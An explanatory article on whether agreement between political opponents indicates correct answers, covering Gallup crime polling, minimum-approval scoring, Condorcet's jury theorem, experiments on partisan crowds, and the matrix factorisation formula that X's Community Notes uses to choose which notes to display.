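# Cross-partisan agreement as a test of correct answers

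## What it means to judge an answer by agreement between opponents

Cross-partisan agreement is approval of the same statement by people from political groups that usually disagree. The social media platform X uses it to choose which user-written corrections appear beneath posts. Organisers of public consultations look for it when they want proposals that divided groups can accept, and researchers have proposed it as a way to evaluate and train AI models. All three uses start from the fact that many political questions have no referee whom both sides trust.

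In October 2024, Gallup's *Smaller Majorities Say Crime In U.S. Is Serious, Increasing* reported that 64% of Americans believed crime in the United States was rising. The figure was 90% among Republicans and 29% among Democrats, the widest gap since Gallup began its polling series in 1989. There are at least three ways to settle who was right.

One way to judge the claim is to ask experts. The federal figures available that autumn covered 2023, and neither of the two sources showed a rise. The FBI, which compiles reports from police forces, found that crime fell, while the Bureau of Justice Statistics found that the rate was unchanged. The FBI (2025) later estimated that violent crime fell by 4.5% in 2024. Another way is to take a majority vote, which would support the claim, since 64% thought there was more crime and 29% thought there was less.

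The remaining option is to accept only an answer that both Republicans and Democrats approve. The claim that crime is rising fails because about 70% of Democrats did not believe it. The claim that crime is falling also fails, because although 60% of Democrats believed it, 90% of Republicans said crime was rising, so at most 10% of them can have agreed. An answer that passed would need different wording, perhaps giving the FBI's number and stating that police reports miss a good deal of crime.

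The experts were right, the vote gave the wrong answer, and requiring approval from both sides produced no answer. Why would anyone prefer to require it?

Majority opinion shifts for reasons that have little to do with the question. Asher's *Americans’ Perceptions Of Crime Are Starting to Reflect Reality* (2026) reports Gallup's latest figures, which show that by November 2026 only 35% of Republicans thought crime had risen over the past year, against 45% of Democrats. This reversed the parties' earlier positions. Crime had kept falling, and the FBI's *UCR Summary of Reported Crimes in the Nation, 2025* (2026) estimates that violent crime fell 9.3% and property crime 12.4% in 2025. But the presidency had changed hands, and people are generally less likely to say crime is rising when their own party holds the White House. Gallup's *Crime in U.S. Seen as Less Serious for Second Straight Year*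 (2025) also describes this pattern, which by Asher's count has held in all but 5 of the last 32 surveyed years.

Experts have a different problem, which is that half the audience may not listen to them. Gallup reported in 2024 that Americans, especially Republicans, rated the FBI and the Justice Department poorly. According to KFF (2026), a health policy research organisation, 85% of Americans trusted the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2020. Fewer than half now trust it on vaccines, and the most recent losses were among Democrats. *Rescuing Counterspeech* (2024) argues that people may disregard a correction because it comes from a source they already distrust. In *The Making of Community Notes*, an interview with the team behind X's corrections programme, Baxter, Coleman and colleagues recall that many users did not want a technology or media company deciding what was misleading,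 so a label from one was unlikely to inform them.

Approval from both sides avoids this problem. A Republican who thinks the FBI falsifies its figures may still take notice when other Republicans accept a statement that those figures support. This is a reason to expect that people will listen to the statement, but showing that it is true requires a separate argument.

### Scoring an answer by its less friendly group

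*Bridging* means selecting content because opposed groups both approve of it, even if something else has more approval in total. The simplest way to do it needs two numbers for each answer. Let p_A be the share of raters in group A who approve the answer and p_B the share in group B. The answer's score is then

min(p_A, p_B),

the lower of the two rates. An answer that 90% of one group and 20% of the other approve scores 0.20. Winning over the last tenth of the friendly group would leave the score where it is, since it rises only when the more reluctant group comes round.

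The four answers below, on whether crime is rising, are invented, as are their approval rates. Group A is 60% of the population and group B is 40%.

| Answer | Group A | Group B | Everyone | min(p_A, p_B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Crime is out of control and the official figures hide it." | 90% | 20% | 62% | 0.20 |
| "Police figures show violent crime falling, though they miss crimes nobody reports." | 55% | 50% | 53% | 0.50 |
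| "It depends on where you live." | 45% | 45% | 45% | 0.45 |
| "Crime is falling, and people who deny it are scaremongering." | 10% | 85% | 40% | 0.10 |

A majority vote picks "out of control". The minimum picks the sentence about police figures and puts "out of control" third. If the group sizes were reversed, so that B had 60% of the people, the scaremongering answer would go from last to first in the majority vote, with 55%. The minimum scores would stay the same because they don't depend on group size. This is much of their appeal to anyone worried about a platform or country where one side is larger.

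In the table, "It depends on where you live" does not win a majority in either group, yet it outranks an answer that 62% of everyone approves. Ranking by the minimum finds the least objectionable answer, but all the answers may be poor. Practical systems therefore add a threshold that an answer has to pass before anyone sees it.

The ranking can also favour a false answer. Gallup's poll numbers can be put into the formula as a rough exercise, although poll responses are not ratings of a written answer. In 2024, the false claim "crime is rising" would have scored 0.29 and the true claim "crime is falling" at most 0.10. By November 2026, after two more years of falling crime, the score of "crime is rising" would have increased to 0.35.

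High scores do occur on very bitter disputes. *Bridging Algorithms as Practical Tools for Depolarisation*, an essay from the Catalan peace institute ICIP, describes online dialogues between Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders that ended with five demands, each with over 90% support on both sides. It must have helped that the participants were peacebuilders. They used Remesh, a platform for large group dialogues that scores comments by this same minimum.

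Other formulas can define an even split differently. *The Structure of Bridging* (Blair, de Raaij and colleagues, 2026) compares Remesh with Polis, a consultation tool that multiplies the groups' approval rates together. Suppose group A has 70 participants, group B has 30, and 60 people in all approve a comment. The minimum is highest when 60% of each group approves, which means 42 people from A and 18 from B. The product is highest when 30 approvers come from each group, so that everyone in B approves but 57% of A does not. Multiplying the rates amounts to counting pairs of approvers from opposite groups, and 30 × 30 makes 900 pairs while 42 × 18 makes 756. If the aim is that neither side can have an answer imposed on it, the minimum looks safer. Maximum equal approval, a stricter related standard that researchers have applied to AI models, selects the answer that both sides approve of equally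 and at the highest achievable rate.

Blair and colleagues make a more basic objection, that Polis and Remesh both divide participants into fixed groups. A comment that unites left and right may still split old from young, and a single left-right division would not show this. They instead use every other comment to divide the participants into those who approve it and those who do not. For each division, they check how well the comment being scored does on both sides, then average the results. On votes from French presidential elections and from Polis, scores of this kind were much more robust to missing votes than Polis's own.

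### What the raters are asked

A rater deciding whether to approve a statement might be judging whether it is true, whether it is helpful, or whether it represents their side fairly.

The sentence "The FBI estimates that violent crime fell by 4.5% in 2024" is true as a report of what the FBI estimated, and a rater who dislikes the FBI can still check it. The same rater may find it unhelpful if the post under discussion was about shoplifting. Someone who believes crime is rising could fairly complain that it leaves out every reason for thinking so. Republicans and Democrats might both accept the sentence "Many Americans think crime is rising because they see disorder that never reaches the police figures" as a fair account of what the worried side believes, without agreeing on whether crime has risen. A min(p_A, p_B) of 0.8 on fairness would therefore mean something quite different from 0.8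 on truth.

Community Notes, the programme on X, asks raters whether a note is helpful, while Polis asks whether they agree or disagree with a comment. The choice of question matters to the designers of Community Notes, who openly accept that helpfulness and truth can differ. Coleman, who runs the product, doubts that a correct note is worth publishing if it will not inform anyone, and thinks a correct note that readers see as biased may reduce trust in the whole system. Baxter, who led the work on the algorithm, expects the difference to be small in practice, since people who have often disagreed tend to agree that a note is helpful only when it is also very accurate. That is an empirical claim about how raters behave, and the wording of the question does not guarantee it.

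How much agreement between opponents shows also depends on the kind of question. Whether violent crime fell in 2024 is a factual question, which records can settle as far as they go. Whether prison sentences should be longer is value-laden, since two people with the same facts can differ over what punishment is for. Many political questions are mixed. In 2024 Gallup also asked how serious a problem crime was, and 78% of Republicans called it extremely or very serious, against 35% of Democrats. Part of that gap is disagreement about how much crime there is, and part is disagreement about how much crime a country should tolerate. People may not even have the same thing in mind, as Asher points out, when one thinks of car break-ins and another of murder. On a value-laden question, no expert has the authority to overrule the raters, so approval from both sides may be close to the most anyone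 can ask for. On a factual question, both sides can be wrong, or only one side can be right, so their approval is at best evidence that an answer is correct. On a mixed question, a high score leaves it unclear whether people agreed on the facts or the values.

### Where the method came from

An early version of this test ran in Australia before the 2013 federal election. A site named YourView let people comment and vote on policy proposals, and gave each participant a credibility rating that rose when people who disagreed with them on the issue supported their comments. For each proposal, the site published the plain percentage in favour and a second percentage that gave more weight to participants with higher ratings.

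Polis went further by identifying the opposing groups from the votes themselves. Participants write short comments on a question and vote agree, disagree or pass on comments by others. The software stores the votes in a table with a row for each person and a column for each comment, and fills each gap with the comment's average vote. It then reduces the table to two dimensions by principal component analysis, a standard technique for finding the directions in which data vary most, which places people who voted alike close together on a map. A clustering algorithm divides the map into two to five groups, and Polis ranks the comments by their approval across those groups, a measure called "group-aware consensus". Participants don't have to declare a party, but the groups depend on the method, and *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* (2026) objects that principal component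 analysis was never meant for yes-or-no votes.

Polis informed Taiwan's national policy on ride-sharing. *It Takes Three to Converse* (2026), which examines 119 Polis conversations, reports that Dutch ministries have been developing their own version of Polis since 2023.

Twitter (now X) opened Birdwatch, the pilot for Community Notes, to 500 contributors in January 2021. The pilot began without a bridging rule, and a note counted as valid if at least 84% of its raters found it helpful. One side could meet that threshold alone if it supplied most of the raters. For example, if 90% of raters belong to one side and 95% of them find a note helpful, the note reaches 85.5% without any approval from the other side. The data were also public, and Baxter and colleagues feared that a plain count of votes would be too easy to manipulate. After trying several kinds of algorithm on the pilot's data,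 they chose one that looks for notes that people with a history of disagreeing agree on.

The term "bridging" came into use at about the same time. Ovadya (2022), in *Bridging-Based Ranking*, explained how recommendation systems might reduce division, and Ovadya and Thorburn (2023), in *Bridging Systems*, developed the idea into a research programme. They use "bridging" more broadly than most people who have adopted the word, calling a system bridging to the extent that it increases mutual understanding and trust across divides. They call approval from people who normally disagree "diverse approval" and treat it as only a promising sign that this is happening. They warn that puppy videos would get plenty of diverse approval without improving political discussion, and that people on the left and the right may share a prejudice against the same minority.

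They write that diverse approval "does not require (epistemic) agreement", meaning agreement about what is true. A positive response is enough, even from people who still disagree about the substance. They add that where the quality of information matters far more than mutual understanding, bridging may be too neutral a goal to pursue on its own. The main theorists of diverse approval therefore did not promise that it would pick out true statements.

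Developers face the same choice between scores when they train AI models. They first train a language model to continue text, then have people rate or compare its answers. They use those ratings to train a second model, the reward model, to predict how people would rate other answers, and then adjust the language model so that its answers get high predicted ratings. Averaging the ratings steers the language model towards what most raters like, while using the lower of two groups' predicted approval rates steers it towards answers that both groups will accept.

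## When agreement between opponents is evidence of truth

Baxter expects opponents to agree on a note mainly when it is accurate. This depends on the idea that partisans tend to err in their own side's favor, as Republicans and then Democrats did on crime. If people from both parties accept the same statement, its truth is a better explanation than party loyalty, which should have put one side off.

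This argument holds only under certain conditions, and a little probability theory is enough to state them.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet considered a jury that votes on a yes-or-no question with a correct answer. If each juror has the same probability p of being right, p is above one half, and the jurors' errors are independent, then a majority of the jury is more likely to be right than any single juror, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the jury grows. If p is 0.6, the majority is right 65% of the time with three jurors, 75% with eleven, and about 98% with 101.

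The theorem requires the jurors' votes to be independent given the truth. This means that, for someone who already knows the correct answer, learning how one juror voted gives no further clue to how another will vote. The votes will still resemble one another, since every juror leans towards the correct answer. Jurors who all read the same misleading newspaper break the independence condition, because when one of them is wrong the others probably are too. If 100 of 101 jurors copy the remaining one, the majority is right 60% of the time, the same as that one juror.

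Under Condorcet's conditions, agreement between opponents is no stronger evidence than agreement between allies. A vote from a juror who is right 60% of the time multiplies the odds on an answer by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and a vote against the answer divides them by 1.5. Only the margin matters, not the jurors' parties, so a jury that splits 60 to 40 provides as much evidence as one that votes 20 to 0.

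Asking opponents is useful because members of the same party don't form their views independently. They share news sources, friends and hopes, so they tend to make the same errors, and asking a thousand Republicans adds little to asking a hundred. People may even adopt their political allies' mistakes on matters unrelated to politics. Marks, Copland and colleagues (2019), in *Epistemic spillovers*, found that participants thought politically like-minded people were better at unrelated tasks, and turned to them even when others were more accurate.

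### What joint approval is worth

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly an observation supports a claim. It is the probability of the observation if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Multiplying the odds of the claim before the observation by this ratio gives the odds after it. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, so the observation is not evidence for or against the claim.

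The numbers in the following example are invented. Take a claim that side A would like to be true. A approves it 90% of the time, whether it is true or false. Side B would rather it were false, and approves it 50% of the time if it is true and 10% of the time if it is false. Given the truth, the two verdicts are independent, so:

P(both approve, if true) = 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45

P(both approve, if false) = 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09

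Joint approval is therefore five times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. Someone who gave the claim a 50% chance of being true should now be 83% confident in it, and someone who gave it a 20% chance should now be 56% confident.

All of this support comes from B. A's approval has a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.9, or 1, so it is no evidence at all. B's approval alone would give 5 to 1.

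The two sides fail to jointly approve a claim of this kind 55% of the time when it is true and 91% of the time when it is false. The absence of joint approval therefore favours falsity by only about 1.65 to 1, and a person who began at even odds should drop to 38%. A reader who sees no approved answer has learned very little. When B approves and A refuses, the evidence still favours truth by 5 to 1 (0.05 against 0.01), but a rule that demands both approvals discards the claim.

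It is still necessary to consult A because the people running a platform don't know in advance which side each claim will suit, and B may be the eager one on the next claim. The minimum formula scores an answer by its less friendly group, so it picks out the informative side without anyone having to identify it.

To extend the example, suppose half of the true claims and half of the false claims suit A, and the rest suit B. Each side approves 90% of the claims that suit it, true or false. Of the claims that don't suit it, each side approves 50% of the true ones and 10% of the false ones. A rater from either side then approves 70% of true claims and 50% of false ones overall, so one rater's approval is only weak evidence of truth. The table shows how strong the evidence is from different raters' approval if you cannot tell which side a claim suits.

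| Who approves | If true | If false | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rater | 0.70 | 0.50 | 1.4 |
| Two raters from the same side | 0.53 | 0.41 | 1.3 |
| Two equally accurate raters with independent errors | 0.49 | 0.25 | 2.0 |
| One rater from each side | 0.45 | 0.09 | 5.0 |

Approval from two raters on the same side is slightly weaker evidence that a claim is true than approval from one, because the claims they approve together are mostly the ones that suit them. Agreement between opponents is stronger evidence than agreement between raters whose errors are independent, because opponents have opposite biases and one of them will be reluctant to accept any given claim. The case for bridging is therefore stronger than Condorcet's theorem alone suggests, as long as the biases are opposed.

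Agreement between opponents loses its value as evidence when both sides like the same falsehood. In the earlier example of a claim that suits A, if B also starts to find false versions attractive and approves 25% of them instead of 10%, the ratio falls from 5 to 2. At 50% the ratio is 1, and joint approval is as common for false claims as for true ones. Above 50%, joint approval is evidence against the claim. This can happen even if the two sides have never spoken to each other, as long as they share a prejudice of the kind that Ovadya and Thorburn worry about, or a flattering belief about their own country.

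Copying does less damage than a shared bias. Suppose neither side wants to hear a claim, and each approves it 50% of the time if it is true and 10% if it is false. If the two sides judge independently, their joint approval favours truth by 25 to 1. If B merely repeats whatever A decides, B's approval adds no evidence, but A's still favours truth by 5 to 1.

### Goldman and Rescher on consensus

In "Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?" (2001), Alvin Goldman imagines a novice who hears two experts disagree and wonders whether to side with the one who has more supporters. Goldman argues that this depends on how the supporters formed their opinion. If a guru's followers accept whatever the guru believes, a thousand of them add no evidence beyond the guru's own opinion, because they would agree with the guru whether the claim was true or false. For the same reason, Goldman would not tell a novice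 to favour creationists over evolutionary scientists just because the creationists were more numerous.

Goldman requires only partial independence. A supporter who talks to the expert, reads the same journals and usually agrees still adds evidence, provided that the supporter is somewhat more likely to agree with the expert's beliefs when they are true than when they are false. Likewise, Republicans and Democrats can watch the same news and argue with each other without invalidating the test. The test fails if one side would have approved the statement whether or not it was true, as A does in the invented example.

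Nicholas Rescher is more sceptical. In *Pluralism* (1993), he argues against the idea that rational people ought to reach consensus. People with different experience have different evidence and may reasonably draw different conclusions from it, so disagreement does not show that anyone has reasoned badly. Agreement is evidence only to the extent that good reasons produced it, and habit, pressure or common interest can also produce it.

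Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, most leading Republicans and many leading Democrats accepted that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. Inspectors later found no stockpiles. The agreement between the parties was poor evidence because both relied largely on the same intelligence assessments. Such agreement might still be politically useful, since it can give a decision legitimacy.

Both philosophers' objections raise empirical questions about whether each side's approval depends on the facts and whether the two sides reach it separately. Several experiments bear on these questions, though none was designed to measure the likelihood ratio of joint approval.

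### Whether partisans respond to facts

Becker, Porter and Centola (2019) tested whether people surrounded by their own party can become more accurate. They recruited 1,120 Republicans and Democrats and asked them for numerical answers to factual questions known to divide the parties, such as how far unemployment had changed under Barack Obama. Some of them shared answers in groups of 35 people from a single party. For each question, they gave an estimate and then revised it twice, each time after seeing the average answer of other members.

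The groups moved closer to the truth. Individual beliefs became 35% more accurate, according to a university news release, *Echo chambers may not be as dangerous as you think* (2019). Members also moved closer to the other party, although they had no contact with it. In *The Wisdom of Partisan Crowds*, Chuang, Suresh and colleagues (2023) reran the design with language models playing the partisans. They calculated that the error of the human groups' averages had fallen by about 33 percentage points. A group whose average began 50% away from the true figure would have finished about 17% away.

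The group's average moved towards the truth because people whose first estimates were more accurate tended to revise them less. This is good evidence that partisans respond to facts, since if loyalty alone had fixed their answers, the better-informed members would have had no reason to revise less. But Becker points out in the release that participants were motivated to be accurate, and that groups who want to stir up controversy may behave differently.

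This experiment did not test agreement between opponents, since nobody saw the other party's answers, but its results show that opponents can err in the same direction. When the researchers asked for the unemployment rate under Obama, Republicans and Democrats both overestimated it, Republicans by more. Members of both parties might therefore have accepted a statement that put unemployment somewhat too high.

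The improvement also complicates Condorcet's condition, because participants who see one another's answers are no longer independent. *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds* (Becker, 2018) argues that influence can make a group's average more accurate when everyone has the same number of connections. If a few people are much more influential than the rest, the group does only as well as those few. A party that follows one leader resembles Goldman's guru and his followers more than it resembles the groups in the 2019 experiment. However, *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* (Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues, 2022), which reanalysed four datasets covering 2,885 people, concludes that the shape of the network cannot predict the outcome unless we also know how the group's first guesses are distributed.

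People outside a laboratory also choose whom to listen to. Derreumaux (2023), in *Enhancing the Wisdom of Partisan Crowds*, asked partisans to judge how a policy that widened access to guns had affected crime. Seeing data made their collective estimates more accurate, and seeing the average estimate of others improved them further. When participants could choose whose estimates to see, they prioritized their own side's, which already leaned in that side's direction, and they still benefited, but less.

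*Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (Allen, Arechar and colleagues, 2021) comes closer to testing mixed crowds on political claims. It used 207 news articles from a set that Facebook's systems had flagged as candidates for fact-checking. Three professional fact-checkers researched each article, while 1,128 Americans each judged a random 20 from the headline and opening sentences. The fact-checkers' accuracy ratings correlated with one another at 0.62, where 1 is perfect agreement. A politically balanced crowd of 12 laypeople correlated with the fact-checkers' average at 0.57, which was not significantly lower. Participants who could also see the publisher's name did slightly better, and a crowd of 22 of them reached 0.66.

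Allen and colleagues then varied the crowd's political make-up. A crowd of 26 Democrats matched the fact-checkers much better than a crowd of 26 Republicans, but not significantly better than a balanced crowd. Replacing half the Democrats with Republicans therefore made little difference. This makes sense if much of the Republicans' disagreement with the fact-checkers was scattered error, which averaging removes.

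The study's evidence about bridging is limited because Allen and colleagues averaged the two parties' ratings. High ratings from one party could therefore offset low ratings from the other, whereas bridging requires approval from both. Calculating the likelihood ratio would require knowing how often raters from both parties accepted the true articles and how often they accepted the false ones. The fact-checkers' ratings, which the study used as its standard of accuracy, are also open to dispute. All three fact-checkers put an article in the same category only 49% of the time. Allen and colleagues also cite a survey in which 70% of Republicans called fact-checkers biased, and Republicans who distrust fact-checkers will not be reassured that a crowd agrees with them.

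### Whether opponents judge separately

*Searching For or Reviewing Evidence Improves Crowdworkers' Misinformation Judgments* (Resnick, Alfayez and colleagues, 2021) reports the most direct test of independence. Paid online workers rated how misleading some 370 articles were, on a scale from 1 to 7. Each article had ratings from 18 liberals, 18 moderates and 18 conservatives under each of three procedures. Some workers just opened the article and rated it. Others also had to search for evidence and submit the best link they found. A third group did not search, and instead reviewed up to four links that the searchers had submitted, including the most popular among liberals and the most popular among conservatives.

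Liberal and conservative workers agreed most when they read the same evidence. The correlation between their average ratings was 0.82 with no research, 0.88 when workers did their own searches and 0.90 when they reviewed common links. If accuracy simply rose with agreement between opponents, the ratings based on common links should also have been the most accurate.

Resnick and colleagues found that the procedure that produced the most agreement between liberals and conservatives produced only the second-most accurate panels. They measured accuracy by how well a panel's average rating predicted the rating of a professional journalist. By this measure, about 15 workers who had searched on their own did as well as a panel of three journalists, while even all 54 workers given common links fell short.

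| Procedure | Liberal–conservative correlation | Workers needed to match two journalists | Workers needed to match three journalists |
|---|---|---|---|
| No research | 0.82 | more than 54 | more than 54 |
| Each worker searches | 0.88 | about 7 | about 15 |
| Workers review common links | 0.90 | about 14 | more than 54 |

Resnick and colleagues suspect that looking at the same links gave the workers the same errors. They describe a rating as the sum of the truth, an error shared by the rater's group, and the individual's own noise. Averaging more raters removes only the noise. On this account, common links could reduce the noise in each rating and bring liberals and conservatives closer together while leaving them with a shared error.

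Workers who searched may have matched the journalists partly because the journalists also searched for evidence on their own. Searching was also more work, and more people dropped out before qualifying for it, which may have left a more conscientious group. The gain in agreement from common links appeared on only some of the articles. On political articles from the Facebook set, the liberal–conservative correlation was 0.69 with no research, 0.81 with searching and 0.79 with common links. Still, this is the only one of these experiments that varied whether opponents judged separately, and its result fits Condorcet's condition. If showing both sides the same material raises their agreement, that agreement is probably weaker evidence than the same level of agreement between people who looked for themselves.

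Opponents who work together do not judge independently, but they can still check each other. *The Wisdom of Polarized Crowds* (Shi, Teplitskiy and colleagues, 2017) studied this on Wikipedia, where editors with different politics have to settle on one version of each article. It examined more than 230,000 articles on politics, social issues and science, and inferred each editor's leaning from how much they had written on conservative and on liberal topics. Articles with more politically mixed editors scored higher for quality. The discussion pages suggest how this came about. Mixed teams argued more, focused more closely on a few contested topics, and more often invoked Wikipedia's rules, such as the requirement of a neutral point of view.

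For political articles, a one-unit rise in polarisation multiplied the odds of a higher quality grade by about 19, against about 2 for social issues and for science. Shi and colleagues measure polarisation as the variance of editors' scores, which run from −1 to +1. The figure of 19 is easy to misread because one unit is the gap between a team whose editors all have the same score and a team split evenly between the two extremes. The variance among all editors of political articles was 0.04. Taken at face value, the estimate implies that a rise of 0.04 would multiply the odds by only about 1.1.

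The study by Shi and colleagues also measured quality rather than truth. A machine-learning model trained on Wikipedia editors' grades scored the articles on features of their content. Nobody assigned editors to teams, so people willing to work with opponents may simply be better editors, as Shi and colleagues acknowledge. The study shows that political opponents can produce good articles together under strong rules, but it doesn't measure how much more often they accept a true sentence than a false one.

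*The Benefit of Collective Intelligence in Community-Based Content Moderation* (Juncosa, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized experiment from the summer of 2023. Working alone, 432 Democrats and Republicans wrote short notes on misleading political posts, in the style of Community Notes. Each person then discussed their note in a chat with a partner from the same party or the other one, and the pair agreed on a joint version. Three doctoral students from outside the United States and a separate sample of 1,610 Democrats and Republicans rated the notes for helpfulness from 0 to 10.

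The doctoral students gave the joint notes an average of 3.4 and the solo notes 2.9. Part of this gain may come from having a second attempt, since everybody wrote alone first. Political mixture clearly helped only on posts from Republican accounts, where mixed pairs improved their notes by 0.78 points and all-Republican pairs by 0.11. On posts from Democratic accounts, the make-up of the pair made no clear difference. All-Democratic pairs did no better than all-Republican pairs on the Republican posts, which suggests that the benefit of mixed pairs didn't come simply from including someone inclined to doubt the post.

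Juncosa and colleagues also told some pairs each other's party and hid it from the rest. The gain from working together was 0.76 points when party was hidden and 0.16 when it was visible. Democratic and Republican raters saw the same drop, and they rated the joint notes from pairs who knew each other's party no better than the notes the partners had written alone. The ratings measure helpfulness, so they can't show that the notes became less accurate, but they do suggest that people take less from a partner's contribution when they know the partner's party. The loss also appeared in same-party pairs, so hostility between opponents can't fully explain it.

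## How Community Notes on X scores agreement

Unlike the researchers in the experiment on pairs, X does not ask people for their party. It has to work out from contributors' ratings who the opponents are before it can look for notes that both sides like.

### From proposal to display

A contributor who thinks a post is misleading writes a short note, nearly always with a link to a source. Other contributors rate the note "Helpful", "Somewhat Helpful" or "Not Helpful", and can select reasons for their rating. AI programs have also been able to propose notes since September 2025, and X scores their notes the same way.

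*Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes the three statuses a note can have. X shows a note to everyone if it is "Currently Rated Helpful". A note that raters on both sides reject becomes "Currently Rated Not Helpful", and every other note stays at "Needs More Ratings". *Algorithmic resolution of crowd-sourced moderation on X in polarized settings across countries* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) analyses the notes that X had released by March 2025. Of those that called a post misleading, 12.0% were Helpful, 2.8% were Not Helpful and 85.2% were at "Needs More Ratings".

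An undecided note may have many conflicting ratings or hardly any. Miller and colleagues, who run the programme, found that 54% of undecided notes have fewer than ten ratings, and in practice a note needs about ten to become Helpful.

After a note qualifies, X waits at least 30 minutes for more ratings before showing it, according to documentation that Community Notes updated in March 2025. X waits up to 180 minutes longer if a separate statistical model predicts that the note will lose its Helpful status. Among notes that became Helpful in early 2025, the median time to reach that status was 4 hours 47 minutes from the note's submission and over 15 hours from the post's publication.

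### The formula

The Twitter staff who designed the scoring published it in 2022. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, predict the rating that user u gives to note n, where Helpful counts as 1, Somewhat Helpful as 0.5 and Not Helpful as 0:

r = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u·f_n

The first term, μ, is the general tendency of all raters to call notes helpful. The second, i_u, is this rater's leniency, since some people approve nearly everything. The two f terms are the viewpoint factors of the rater and the note. Their product raises the predicted rating when they have the same sign and lowers it when their signs differ. The remaining term, i_n, is the note's helpfulness score, the part of its ratings that leniency and viewpoint do not explain.

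This kind of model is called matrix factorisation, and streaming and shopping sites have long used it for recommendations. They use the product of the factors to predict what each customer will like. Community Notes estimates the product so that it can exclude it from the ranking, and ranks notes by i_n.

Nobody types in the viewpoints. The software starts from arbitrary small numbers and adjusts all of them, step by step, to make this total as small as possible:

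Σ (actual rating − predicted rating)² + 0.15 × (i_u² + i_n² + μ²) + 0.03 × (f_u² + f_n²)

The first part is the ordinary least-squares error. The other two are penalties that grow as the estimates move away from zero, known as regularisation. Suppose two raters keep approving the same notes while a third keeps rejecting them. The errors shrink if the first two raters get factors of one sign and the third gets the opposite sign, so camps emerge from the pattern of ratings, though which camp is positive is arbitrary.

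The formula contains no information about whether a note is true. It does not use the text of the post, the linked source or the verdicts of fact-checkers, so two notes with the same ratings from the same people get the same score even if one is false.

### A worked example

The effect of the formula is easiest to see without the penalties. Let μ be 0.3 and let every rater have a leniency of zero. Half the raters have a viewpoint factor of +1 and the other half −1. If the first half all rate a note Helpful and the second half all rate it Not Helpful, the fit has to satisfy two equations:

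1.0 = 0.3 + i_n + f_n

0 = 0.3 + i_n − f_n

Adding them gives i_n = 0.2, and subtracting them gives f_n = 0.5. Wojcik and colleagues set the threshold for display at 0.40, so X withholds this note. The table adds four more notes, with the average rating from each side.

| Average from +1 | Average from −1 | All raters | Helpfulness score i_n | Note's viewpoint f_n | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
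| 1.0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.50 | withheld |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0 | shown |
| 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.35 | withheld |
| 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0 | withheld |
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.25 | shown |

X withholds the third note although 65% of raters approve it. It would also withhold a note that 90 raters at +1 approve and 10 raters at −1 reject. That note has 90% approval, enough to pass the pilot's old 84% rule, but the two equations are the same as before, so i_n is still 0.2.

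The score estimates how a rater in the middle would judge a note, so strong enthusiasm on one side can make up for lukewarm approval on the other. Community Notes therefore shows the fifth note, which half of one side rejects, and withholds the fourth, which has 65% approval on each side. Ranking notes by the lower of the two sides' approval rates would put the fourth ahead of the fifth. On a graph with raters' viewpoints on the horizontal axis and their ratings on the vertical axis, the model fits a straight line to each note's points once the raters' own numbers are fixed. The line's slope is f_n, and its height at viewpoint zero, less μ, is i_n.

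X now limits how far this can go. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the June 2025 code requires the score i_n to exceed 0.4, as before, and the slope f_n to lie between −0.5 and +0.5. If raters at +0.5 and −0.5 gave average ratings of 1.0 and 0.44, the note would have a score of 0.42 but a slope of 0.56, and X would withhold it. The paper also puts μ at 0.17 on the full data, so a rater in the middle has to rate a note above about 0.57 on the scale from 0 to 1 for it to pass, compared with 0.70 in the example.

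### Why the fit penalises helpfulness more than viewpoint

The penalty on i_n is five times the penalty on f_n, which matters most when only one side has rated a note. Suppose ten raters, all at +0.5, rate a note Helpful and nobody else rates it. With μ at 0.3, there is 0.7 left to explain, so i_n + 0.5 × f_n must come to about 0.7. Different splits fit the ratings equally well. The note may be helpful to everyone, with i_n at 0.7 and f_n at zero, or it may only appeal to this side, with i_n at zero and f_n at 1.4.

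The two explanations fit the ratings equally well, but their penalties differ. The first has a penalty of 0.15 × 0.7², or 0.074, and the second has a penalty of 0.03 × 1.4², or 0.059. The penalty is lowest for a mixture of the two, with i_n at 0.31 and f_n at 0.77, so X withholds the note. If both penalty weights were 0.15, i_n would be 0.55, and X would show everyone a note that only one side had rated.

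Wojcik and colleagues chose the heavier penalty because they cared more about keeping poor notes off the platform than about publishing every good one. With this penalty, the model attributes ratings to viewpoint as far as it can before attributing them to a note's general helpfulness.

This gives raters near the middle a lot of influence. If the ten raters stood at +0.1, viewpoint could explain very little of their approval, i_n would be about 0.66, and the note would pass both conditions. That is sensible if they are centrists, but the penalties also pull the factors of people with few ratings towards zero. *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (2026) shows that a rater about whom the data reveal little looks the same as a neutral rater, whose opinion counts most. X leaves out people with fewer than ten ratings, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

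The model also pulls the score of a note with few ratings towards zero, because the penalty on the score stays fixed while the evidence grows with each rating. How much it does so depends on how the code weighs errors against penalties. Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), in *Two Fault Lines*, refitted the model to 212.9 million ratings and summed the errors, as they report X's open-source code does. With errors summed, a note whose balanced ratings point to a score of 0.41 gets 0.398 from five ratings and 0.404 from ten. The pull would decide the outcome only for notes close to the threshold.

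A shortage of raters does more harm. Andreou and Sirivianos found that 7.8% of notes in Greek were displayed, against 10.9% of notes worldwide. When they held the number of ratings per note constant, the Greek figure rose to 11.7%, slightly above the worldwide rate. Hindi was the only language that stayed below the worldwide rate. The lower Greek figure came from a lack of raters rather than from how the notes were scored.

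### What the viewpoint factor measures

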